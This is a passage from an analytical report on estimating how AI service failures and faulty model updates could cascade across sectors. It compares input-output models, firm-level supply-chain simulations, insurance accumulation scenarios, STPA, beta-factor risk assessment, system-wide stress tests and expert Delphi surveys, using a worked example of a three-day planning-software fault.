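| 0 | 20 percent | 8 percent | 0 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 percent | 9.1 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 26.7 percent | 14.7 percent | 13.3 percent |
| 0.9 | 36.4 percent | 24.4 percent | 32.7 percent |

Finance supplies neither of the other sectors in this example, so an error in its coefficients affects only its own calculated loss. Doubling its dependence on AI services to 0.8 raises that loss to 17.5 percent and leaves the other sectors' losses unchanged.

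The model is linear, so doubling the direct loss doubles every other loss. This can't be right for severe failures, because with power's dependence at 0.9, a direct loss of 60 percent of AI services would produce a total loss of 109 percent of those services.

The basic model also leaves out adaptation. Nobody draws on stocks, switches supplier or goes back to manual work, unless the analyst has already allowed for this by lowering a coefficient. Nor does the model show how long the losses take to develop. Later versions add time by moving each sector only part of the way towards its final loss in each period:

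q(t+1) = q(t) + k(Aq(t) + c − q(t))

If k is 0.1 per hour for finance, and AI services and power have already reached their final losses, finance has lost about 5.2 percent of its function after eight hours, rather than 9.1 percent. Analysts still have to estimate k, which may differ greatly between a card payment and a mortgage application.

### Why spending is a poor guide to dependence

Crowther and Haimes (2005) describe the inoperability model as inexpensive and computationally efficient. One reason is that governments already publish input-output tables. According to the University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications*, researchers there used data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and applied the model to events such as the 2003 blackout and Hurricane Katrina. Applying a model to a past event tests it only if researchers compare its estimate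 with a separate measurement of the loss.

Inoue and Todo (2018), in *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes*, made such a comparison for the 2011 earthquake in Japan. They used the Leontief calculation on which the inoperability model is based, not the model itself. It produced a much smaller loss than Japan's index of industrial production showed. They attribute the difference to bottlenecks, which the calculation ignores. A factory that lacks one essential part may have to stop even if it has all the others.

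The error could be larger for AI services, which can be hard to do without even when they cost little, as with gas. Suppose finance spends 0.5 percent of its budget on AI services, and an analyst uses 0.005 as the coefficient instead of 0.4. The estimated loss in finance then falls from 9.1 percent to 0.7 percent, and most of that 0.7 percent comes from the loss of power. Spending can also exaggerate dependence, as when a bank pays for an expensive AI trial it could suspend for a month without harm.

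National tables generally include AI services in broader categories such as software and data processing. Even a table with a separate row for AI services would not record whether a hospital used them to order blood or to write its newsletter.

### Simulating firms one by one

An agent-based model represents each firm separately and gives it rules to follow. It can therefore include inventories, delays and substitution, and show that two firms in the same industry have very different exposure to a failure.

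Inoue and Todo built such a model from the records of Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit agency that asks Japanese firms to name their suppliers and customers. After they removed firms without sales data, 887,715 firms and 3,223,137 links remained. The records did not show how much each firm bought from each supplier, so they estimated this by dividing each supplier's sales among its customers in proportion to the customers' size, then adjusting the totals to match the national input-output table.

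Each simulated day runs roughly as follows:

1. Each firm orders what it needs to meet recent demand and gradually restore its stocks.
2. It works out how much it can make, given its undamaged capacity and its scarcest input.
3. It makes that amount or the amount its customers have ordered, whichever is smaller.
4. If it can't fill every order, it rations its output among its customers.
5. Damaged firms repair part of the remaining damage, and do so faster if their trading partners are undamaged.

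Stocks can stop a small disruption completely. In the version that best matched the 2011 earthquake, firms held an average of nine days' stock, and damaged firms began to recover after six days, at up to 2.5 percent of the remaining damage per day. At that rate, a supplier that loses 15 percent of its capacity falls short by a total of about seven days' supply before it recovers, so a customer with nine days' stock never has to slow down. If the supplier loses 30 percent, the shortfall is about 14 days' supply, and the customer's stock runs out after about six weeks.

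In the model, a firm can make up for one supplier's missing deliveries with those of another in the same sector only if it already buys from both, because it cannot find new suppliers. On the other hand, the model treats everything a sector makes as interchangeable, which could understate the damage. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) later studied how the results change when a simulation distinguishes between products and between a firm's separate sites.

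The rationing rule also matters a great deal. In an earlier model by the economist Stéphane Hallegatte, a firm short of goods cut all its customers' deliveries by the same proportion. Inoue and Todo found that under this rule, damage of 10 percent to firms could bring the whole supply network to a halt, which they considered unrealistic. Their own rule first fills every order up to the same percentage of the customer's usual purchases, so a customer that places an unusually large order has to wait for the extra goods.

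### How well did the simulation match the 2011 earthquake?

Inoue and Todo estimate in *Propagation of economic shocks through supply chains* (2019) that the earthquake directly reduced production by 0.02 percent of GDP and indirectly, through supply chains, by 2.3 percent, about 100 times as much. In their simulation, the shock reached Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka within 20 days.

The simulation followed actual industrial production fairly closely, but the researchers had chosen its settings to do so. In the 2018 version, they tried 8,400 combinations of stock levels, delays and recovery rates and kept the one that best matched the monthly index. The simulation still missed part of the fall in the first two months. The researchers suggest that firms had cut production as a precaution, which the model does not include. A stronger test would be to use the same settings to predict the effects of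 a different disaster.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with that of Carvalho and colleagues, who used many of the same trading links. The indirect loss alone is about five times the total reduction in GDP growth that they estimated. Part of the difference may come from the index, which covers mining and manufacturing. Those industries are probably more vulnerable to missing parts than the rest of the economy, and Inoue and Todo acknowledge that the index may overstate the loss. The simulation also left out the electricity shortage after the Fukushima nuclear accident, so some of the lost production it attributes to supply chains may have been due to lack of power. The model also omits imports and government spending, which would have supported GDP.

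The researchers then used the 2011 settings to forecast the effects of an earthquake in the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast. They estimated a direct loss of 0.47 percent of GDP and an indirect loss of 10.6 percent. The direct loss is more than 20 times as large as in 2011, but the indirect loss is less than five times as large. A factory that has already stopped for lack of one part loses nothing more when a second part fails to arrive, so scaling up the 2011 indirect loss in proportion to the direct loss would greatly overstate the damage.

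Inoue and Todo also removed one firm at a time, in 7,332 separate simulations. In 86.6 percent of them, the economy lost less than 0.001 percent of its annual output, mainly because customers already had other suppliers. Assessors could safely have treated those failures as contained. But just under a tenth of the firms each caused a loss of more than 10 percent. This second result cannot be realistic, because if tens of thousands of Japanese firms could each do that much damage by disappearing, ordinary bankruptcies would regularly cause national depressions. The simulation excluded recovery and new suppliers, which are how economies usually deal with a bankruptcy.

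The comparisons between different networks may be more reliable than the totals. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) reports that a network's structure affects both how fast a shock spreads and how much it eventually costs. The simulated damage was smaller when the researchers replaced the real supply chains with random links. Hubs with very many trading partners speed up the spread. Loops, such as a computer maker whose suppliers use its computers, can make the damage last longer, particularly if inputs are hard to replace. In some runs, production began to recover after about two months and then fell again.

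A similar simulation for AI would need different rules. A customer cannot stockpile answers to questions nobody has asked, so the equivalent of nine days' stock is the time the customer's staff can manage without the service. A provider that is short of computing power must decide whose requests to serve first, and Hallegatte's example suggests that this choice could change the result completely. To model wrong answers, the simulation would also need a rule for how often each organisation notices an error before acting on it. A supply-chain model has no such rule, because a factory usually knows when a delivery is missing.

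### How insurers add up claims from one event

Insurers use the term accumulation for the build-up of claims from a single event across many policies. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

total claims = policyholders × share affected × average claim

The average claim depends on the contracts as well as the damage. A policy may pay nothing for the first several hours of an outage, and it has an upper limit on how much it pays. Insurers can therefore pay very little for a disruption that costs the economy a great deal.

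Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies on nine scenarios that estimate the wider economic damage from a disruption. In one, published in October 2023, hackers attack a major payments system and disrupt business around the world (Lloyd's, 2023). The model compares GDP in 107 countries over the next five years with what it would have been without the attack.

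| Severity | Probability | Loss over five years | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32 percent | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
| Severe | 0.50 percent | About $9 trillion | About $46 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12 percent | $16 trillion | $19 billion |

The loss for the middle case follows from the published average of $3.5 trillion, though Lloyd's did not state it in its announcement. The cases' contributions add up to Lloyd's figure for the expected loss, about $140 billion. If the attack happens, the average loss is almost 400 times the roughly $9 billion that businesses worldwide paid for cyber insurance in a year, so insurers could cover only a small part of it.

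Lloyd's is unclear about the period its probabilities cover. It describes them as covering five years, but also calls the three cases 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which would make the probabilities annual. If they are annual, the chance of an attack within five years is about 18 percent instead of 4 percent, and the expected loss over that period is about $640 billion instead of $140 billion. An assessor who copied the lower figure without checking its period could be wrong by a factor of more than four.

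No attack of this kind has happened, so nobody can check the estimate against a real one. Lloyd's presents the scenarios as aids to thinking about plausible futures rather than as predictions. They can still help an insurer decide which losses to add together. The model adds up losses from every country for an event with worldwide effects, such as a pandemic, but assesses each country separately for a volcanic eruption, because it does not assume that several large volcanoes erupt at once. An assessor of AI would have to make the same choice, and losses from a fault in a model with customers in many countries should clearly be added together.

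Lloyd's uses a separate set of "realistic disaster scenarios" to supervise its syndicates, the groups that provide insurance in the market. Twice a year, each syndicate estimates what it would lose in each disaster. As a guideline, the loss after reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) should not exceed 30 percent of the syndicate's required capital plus its expected profit.

The cyber scenarios in this set are changing. According to the Lloyd's document *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, users had questioned whether the existing ones were still relevant, and work on four new ones began in late 2025. Syndicates had to report on the new scenarios twice during 2026 while still reporting on the old ones, so that Lloyd's could compare the losses.

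Regulators can also test how insurers respond to several shocks at once. In May 2026, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority ran a three-week exercise that included a worldwide market downturn and a cyber event that disrupted manufacturing. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents firms in the Lloyd's market, described it as a "fire drill" rather than a test of the insurers' models. Such an exercise can show that a firm takes too long to calculate its losses, but it can't show whether the calculation is right.

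Real outages give insurers some evidence, but the losses remain uncertain even afterwards. CyberCube's highest estimate of insured losses from the Amazon outage of October 2025 was about 15 times its lowest. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reported that another technology provider's outage the following month cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion.

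### What the AI scenarios leave out

In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members about AI losses and received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, the people who decide which risks to insure. Respondents rated a system outage caused by an AI malfunction the most plausible of the four scenarios with enough answers to analyse, but expected the losses to be minor. More than a third thought a claim might come to about 15 percent of the policy's limit, while a quarter thought it could reach the full limit.

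Those answers concern the size of an individual loss, so they help little in estimating accumulation. A claim for 15 percent of a €1 million limit is €150,000, but if 5,000 policyholders each make such a claim on the same day, the insurer owes €750 million.

The full list of 65 scenarios also separates losses by class of insurance. For example, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) lists contaminated drinking water from an AI-controlled system under accident and health insurance. The same contamination could lead to claims from businesses that had to close, or against the water company. If an insurer assigned each class to a different team, each team could repeat the containment assumption by treating the loss as confined to its own class.

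In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 CyberCube report, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum group AI events by how they cause harm. Their six families include wrong information that a person acts on, bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself, and failures in technology that many organisations share. This last family covers corrupted models as well as outages, and Laux and colleagues note that one event could affect every user of a model. The report provides a framework for estimating losses but does not estimate them.

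It also includes a cause that an engineer might overlook, a government forcing a company to withdraw a model. This happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, and the model did not return until 1 July. The withdrawal is a poor test of how customers would cope with losing an established model, because few could have come to depend on this one in three days.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that existing methods have difficulty modelling failures of widely used AI models, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Modellers can use the location of each insured building to model a hurricane, but they have no comparable map for an AI failure.

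### Who depends on which model, and for what

Laux and colleagues explain how little an insurer can see from outside a company. A scan of the company's internet connections may show that it uses Claude, but not what for. Suppose an insurer finds that 3,000 of its policyholders use a certain provider, and that each one that cannot trade without the service would claim €200,000 after a long outage. The claims would total €30 million if 5 percent of the 3,000 are in that position and €300 million if half are, and the insurer could not tell from the scan which to expect.

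Asking policyholders how they use AI would help, but their answers would soon be out of date. Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete, because companies use AI so widely and change that use so quickly. They think insurers will eventually need to observe customers' use of AI more often, with their consent. The Lloyd's Market Association found that insurers collected little information about this use and had few claims to learn from.

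Each of the models in this section would need some of the following information:

| Missing information | Who is most likely to have it | What it would determine |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version an organisation uses, including inside other companies' software | AI providers and software companies | How many users share a cause of failure |
| Which tasks depend on it | The organisation | How much harm an outage or a wrong answer does |
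| How long staff can work without it | The organisation, if it has tried | When the disruption starts to spread |
| Which backup it would use, and where that backup runs | The organisation and cloud companies | Whether substitution works when everyone needs it |
| Whom a provider would serve first in a shortage | The provider | Which customers stop first |

Part of this record exists in finance, where the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology providers, including the functions that the services support. But a bank's register does not cover the water utility that the bank depends on, and a contract with a software company may not specify which AI model the software uses.

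Research on supply chains has the same gap. Pichler and colleagues (2023), in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, point out that researchers and policymakers usually lack even national maps of which firms supply which others. They argue that without such maps, nobody can predict how a disruption will spread from firm to firm.

Japan's records suggest that a map can be useful even if it starts from incomplete answers. Each firm could name at most 24 suppliers and 24 customers, but the combined records showed the largest hubs because so many smaller firms had named them. A survey of AI use could similarly ask each organisation to name the few services it would miss most and the tasks those services perform. Software companies would have to answer too, because their customers may not know which models the software uses.

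## Methods for finding interactions where data are scarce

Until someone carries out such a survey, assessors have to look for links without knowing who depends on which model. They can borrow methods from engineers, financial supervisors and forecasters, who have long had to assess failures with few records to go on.

Suppose several software companies have built the same AI model into the programs their customers use to plan daily operations. After an update, the model underestimates customers' needs by about a fifth, and nobody corrects it for three days. A hospital orders too little intravenous fluid, a water utility orders too little chlorine, and a freight company assigns too few lorries to medical deliveries. The orders look plausible and the software runs normally. Each shortage is small, but the hospital and the utility would both usually cover a shortage by asking the freight company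 for an urgent delivery.

### Unsafe instructions when nothing has broken

The model's error starts the trouble, but the trouble lasts three days because of how the people and software around the model interact. An analyst who asked only how each part could break might miss this, since the servers, lorries and pumps all work. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for such cases. She treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

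Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. An analyst could apply them to the three-day fault as follows:

1. Decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would cause a loss in bad enough conditions. Here the loss is that patients go without treatment, and one hazard is that the hospital and the freight company are both short of what they need. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: they must not both run short at once.
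2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The model instructs the ordering software, pharmacists can change an order, and the developer can withdraw an update.
3. Examine each instruction for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe instruction and how it would lead to a loss.

In the third stage, analysts consider the same four possibilities for every instruction. For the developer's decision to withdraw the update, they might write:

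| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The developer leaves the faulty update running |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The developer withdraws the model without a replacement, and every customer loses its planning software at once |
| It comes at the wrong time | The developer acts on the third day, after the short orders have gone out |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | The developer restores the old version for a day, then reinstalls the faulty one |

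The analyst then asks why the developer might wait three days. Perhaps a pharmacist reports a strange order to the company that sold the hospital its software, while the utility and the freight company complain to two other software companies. Staff at each software company are supposed to contact the developer after five complaints, but each company has received only one, so the developer hears nothing even though everyone has followed procedure.

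*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. In this case, the remedy is to give complaints a direct route to the developer, which a test of the model's accuracy would not have suggested.

STPA can take fairly little staff time. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

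But STPA does not produce probabilities, so analysts can end up with a long list of unsafe instructions and little idea which are likely. They also still have to decide what to include in the system. Mylius's demonstration concerns the theft of an AI company's secrets, so it reasonably defines the system as that company, but an analyst who used the same boundary for the three-day fault would leave out the hospital.

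Some assessors may never use STPA. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends it for risks with feedback loops and cascades, and traditional techniques for risks with a linear path from cause to harm. Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as linear. A linear path may describe how an attacker gets and releases a pathogen, but this classification could discourage assessors from asking how the resulting epidemic would interact with a shortage of hospital supplies.

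### Counting failures that share a cause

Assessors can use probabilistic risk assessment, which became established in the aerospace and nuclear industries, to estimate how often two safeguards would fail together. They break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each. They use event trees to work forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes, and fault trees to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

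Nuclear engineers allow for shared causes with the beta factor, which Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its backups. If each of two pumps has a probability Q of failing when needed, the probability that both fail is approximately:

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If Q is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, both pumps fail about once in 925 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. The earlier example of ten sectors that share a tenth of their risk uses the same idea, with β also at 10 percent.

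Engineers estimate β by sorting the failures in operating records by cause. Suppose the combined records of many two-pump plants include 90 cases in which one pump failed by itself and five in which both failed from a shared cause. That makes 100 pump failures, ten of them from a shared cause, so β is 10 percent. Values between 1 and 10 percent are common. A single plant has too few joint failures to give a useful estimate, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects records from across the industry. The simplest version of the method assumes that a shared cause disables every backup, while later versions allow it to disable only some of them.

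Records cannot show a shared weakness that has never caused a failure. On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. The plant had several emergency cooling systems so that one could take over if another failed, but cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and operators had to keep the core under water with pumps meant for other purposes.

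Tracing the cables through the building could have exposed this danger, but counting past pump failures would not have. Regulators later required American plants to separate the cables of backup systems or protect them from fire.

An assessor of AI has to do both jobs. Instead of tracing cables, the assessor would find out which model each software product uses. To estimate β, the assessor would need records of how many customers each past fault affected. Even good records might soon be out of date, because developers often replace a model within months, whereas a type of pump can stay in service for decades.

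### Adapting the nuclear method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for tracing how an AI system could harm society. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and other systems, and the parts of society it could affect. They build scenarios forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, much as engineers do with event trees and fault trees.

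The workbook's main addition on the spread of harm is a list of "propagation operators", mechanisms by which a risk grows or changes from one step to the next. Three of them fit the three-day fault. Small shortages add up (accrual), several software products make the same error because they use the same model (correlation), and staff who have come to rely on the software stop questioning its orders (entrainment). More detailed assessments also include a matrix that prompts assessors to consider whether two features of a system could together create a risk that neither would create alone.

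Assessors have data on few of these steps, so they choose from broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of giving exact figures. They also have to consider how the steps depend on each other. For example, staff at all three organisations might accept the wrong orders for the same reason, such as a screen that marks the orders as routine.

The workbook's report card gives the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their total. This prevents averaging from obscuring the most serious scenario, but it can hide the combined risk of many smaller ones. If twenty independent scenarios each have a 1 percent chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent. A separate table lists how many scenarios fall into each risk level, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

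Many of the disruptions described earlier stopped at the first customer or soon afterwards, so the claim by Wisakanto and colleagues that AI risks "rarely remain contained" is too strong as a starting point. An assessor who applies every propagation operator to every scenario could make containment look rarer than it is.

The method also does not yet have an equivalent of the beta factor. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the lack of a way to model correlated failures across several AI systems a crucial gap, which they leave to future research. They acknowledge that a detailed assessment needs specialists from several fields and could be too expensive or slow for some organisations. The workbook was still in early user testing when they described it, so there was no record of how well its estimates matched later events.

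### Letting organisations react to each other

In a system-wide stress test, organisers describe the same shock to many organisations, ask what each would do, and work out how those actions would affect the others. The Bank of England (2024) carried out what it called the world's first exercise of this kind, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. The firms described how they would respond to two weeks of severe market turmoil that followed a geopolitical shock and included the collapse of a hedge fund. According to *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the organisers based a second round on the behaviour and interactions they had seen in the first.

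Many firms had planned to raise cash through repo, which is borrowing with bonds as security. The banks could have lent more but generally would not provide extra repo at the start of the shock, and some would not renew existing loans. Firms in several sectors also wanted to sell sterling corporate bonds at the same time, but too few buyers were willing, which the Bank described as a "jump to illiquidity".

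The market for British government bonds coped better, partly because firms and regulators had strengthened it after earlier crises. However, if there had been further sales, the banks would soon have become unwilling to buy more. The Bank concluded that studying each sector separately would not have revealed these interactions.

A similar exercise for the three-day fault could begin by asking each organisation what it would do when it discovered the error. The hospital and the utility might both plan to order urgent deliveries. The freight company might plan to switch off its planning software and cancel half its routes while staff drew up new ones. In the second round, the organisers would tell the hospital that no lorry was coming and ask what it would do next.

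Such exercises are slow, and they cover only the scenarios that organisers choose. The Bank launched its exercise in June 2023 and published the final report 17 months later. It cautioned that a different shock, or firms with different investments, would have led to different outcomes. People may also act differently in a real crisis than they said they would.

The Bank of England is now extending its tests to AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that the Bank was considering a test. A month later, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI. The Bank was also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once.

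These plans concern finance, so a hospital could not use them to find out whether its freight company could deliver. They may also need AI agents as a new kind of participant. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the Bank's concern that AI agents at different firms could respond to similar information and make markets more volatile. Managers may not be able to predict what their agents would do, so organisers might have to run the agents in a simulated market.

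Darius and colleagues used written scenarios to look for such interactions, which is cheaper. But because they decided how every agent would behave, they could not be surprised by another organisation's plans as the Bank's participants were.

### Working back from a collapse

In a reverse stress test, an organisation assumes that it has collapsed and works out what could have caused the collapse. British regulators have required many banks and insurers to run these tests since 2010, partly because managers tend to choose shocks they expect to survive for ordinary stress tests.

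Suppose the hospital assumes it has run out of intravenous fluid. It normally keeps a four-day supply. If deliveries fall to four fifths of use for three days, the hospital draws down 0.6 of a day's supply and has 3.4 days left. That shortfall alone does not exhaust the supply. The hospital runs out only if deliveries then stop completely for more than 3.4 days.

The next step is to ask what could stop deliveries for that long. The freight company might have to plan every route by hand after switching off the faulty software, and the employees who used to do this might have left. The hospital can now ask the freight company whether its current staff could plan the routes by hand, and the company could find out with a one-day drill.

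A reverse stress test does not show how likely the collapse is. The result also depends on which collapse people start from. If the hospital considers only a lack of fluid, it could miss a failure of its water supply.

### Asking experts

Where nobody has measurements, assessors often ask experts for estimates. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior expert.

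Saeri, Graham and colleagues used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

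The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for dangerous capabilities. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures, they still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 at 5 percent or more. They considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors.

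These results do not show the probability of at least one catastrophe. Suppose that 18 risks each have exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is 85 percent, but if they always occur together, it is 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

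The design also makes links between risks hard to see. The three-day fault could count as false information, overreliance on AI or a system failure, which the experts rated separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that some risks interact, even though the survey forced them into distinct categories. The scale also had a gap, since a $50 billion loss was too large for the severe level, which ended at $10 billion, and too small for the catastrophic level.

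The experts may be more worried than other well-informed people, since some volunteered for the study and all rated risks in their own fields. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is a good reason to investigate these risks, but Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

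Experts' guesses are even less reliable when used as multipliers for interactions. Suppose one expert thinks each of three links in a cascade multiplies the damage by 1.5, and another thinks each multiplies it by 5. An initial loss of €10 million becomes about €34 million on the first estimate and €1.25 billion on the second. Both guesses might seem reasonable for a single link, but over three links the results differ by a factor of 37.

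Agreement among experts does not make up for scarce data. Further rounds of a Delphi study can bring their answers closer together without adding any observations of real cascades. Experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. In the MIT study, the 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the average is from the truth.

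An assessor can label such multipliers as guesses and show how the result changes across the whole range. The assessor can also ask about quantities that somebody could check, such as how long the freight company would need to plan its routes by hand. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. But the method works best when the test questions resemble the real one, and there are few past AI cascades to base them on.

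### What each method adds, and what it costs

| Method | What assessors can find | What they can miss | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Missing information and badly timed instructions, even when every part works | How likely each problem is | Two engineers, part-time for five months, in Google's pilot |
| Probabilistic assessment | How much a shared cause raises the chance of joint failure | Shared causes that nobody has traced | Specialists in several fields, with access to the developer's data |
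| System-wide exercise | Plans that rely on help others do not intend to give | Shocks outside the scenario | About 50 firms and 17 months at the Bank of England |
| Reverse stress test | How much has to go wrong before a service collapses | Collapses that nobody thought to consider | Can start with one organisation, but needs answers from its suppliers |
| Delphi study | Which risks worry experts, and where they disagree | Links between categories, and mistakes that most experts share | 272 experts and three rounds over three months in the MIT study |

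An assessor with little money could start with STPA and a reverse stress test, then use a larger exercise to check the links that seem most dangerous. A Delphi study could help the assessor choose which sectors to include. Probabilistic assessment becomes more useful as records of shared faults accumulate.

### From findings to requirements

Like the earlier eight-sector fault, the three-day fault would not cross any of the developers' existing capability thresholds. A developer could add a threshold based on use, so that stronger safeguards apply once a single version of a model plans operations for essential services in several sectors. Based on the STPA, those safeguards could include a direct route for customers' complaints and a tested way to restore the previous version.

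An assessor could use a reverse stress test to set the deadline for restoring the old version. Suppose the freight company needs three and a half days to resume deliveries after it discovers the fault. A three-day fault would leave the hospital without fluid for a little over two hours. If the developer restored the old version within two and a half days, the hospital would not run out. Alternatively, the hospital could keep another half-day's supply, which might cost less than forcing the developer to act faster. An assessor who looked only at the developer would miss this option.

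A regulator could set a limit on joint failures. Suppose a hospital's main ordering system and its backup each have a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the regulator will accept no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that both fail. If β, the share of each system's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10 percent, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 925, which is over the limit. If the hospital replaces the backup with one that uses a different method and reduces β to 4 percent, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,030, which is within the limit. Without records from which to estimate β, the regulator could instead require the two systems to use different models and data centres, and could test both on the same difficult cases.

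*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities. A single test before release would not be enough to meet that constraint if later updates changed what the model could do. For the three-day fault, the equivalent would be to repeat the tests whenever an update or a large new group of customers changed how far an error could spread.

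The same methods can justify a lighter requirement. If the freight company shows in a drill that its staff can replan the routes by hand within a day, the hospital will still have more than two days' supply when deliveries resume. The regulator would then not need to impose a two-and-a-half-day deadline on the developer to protect the hospital.
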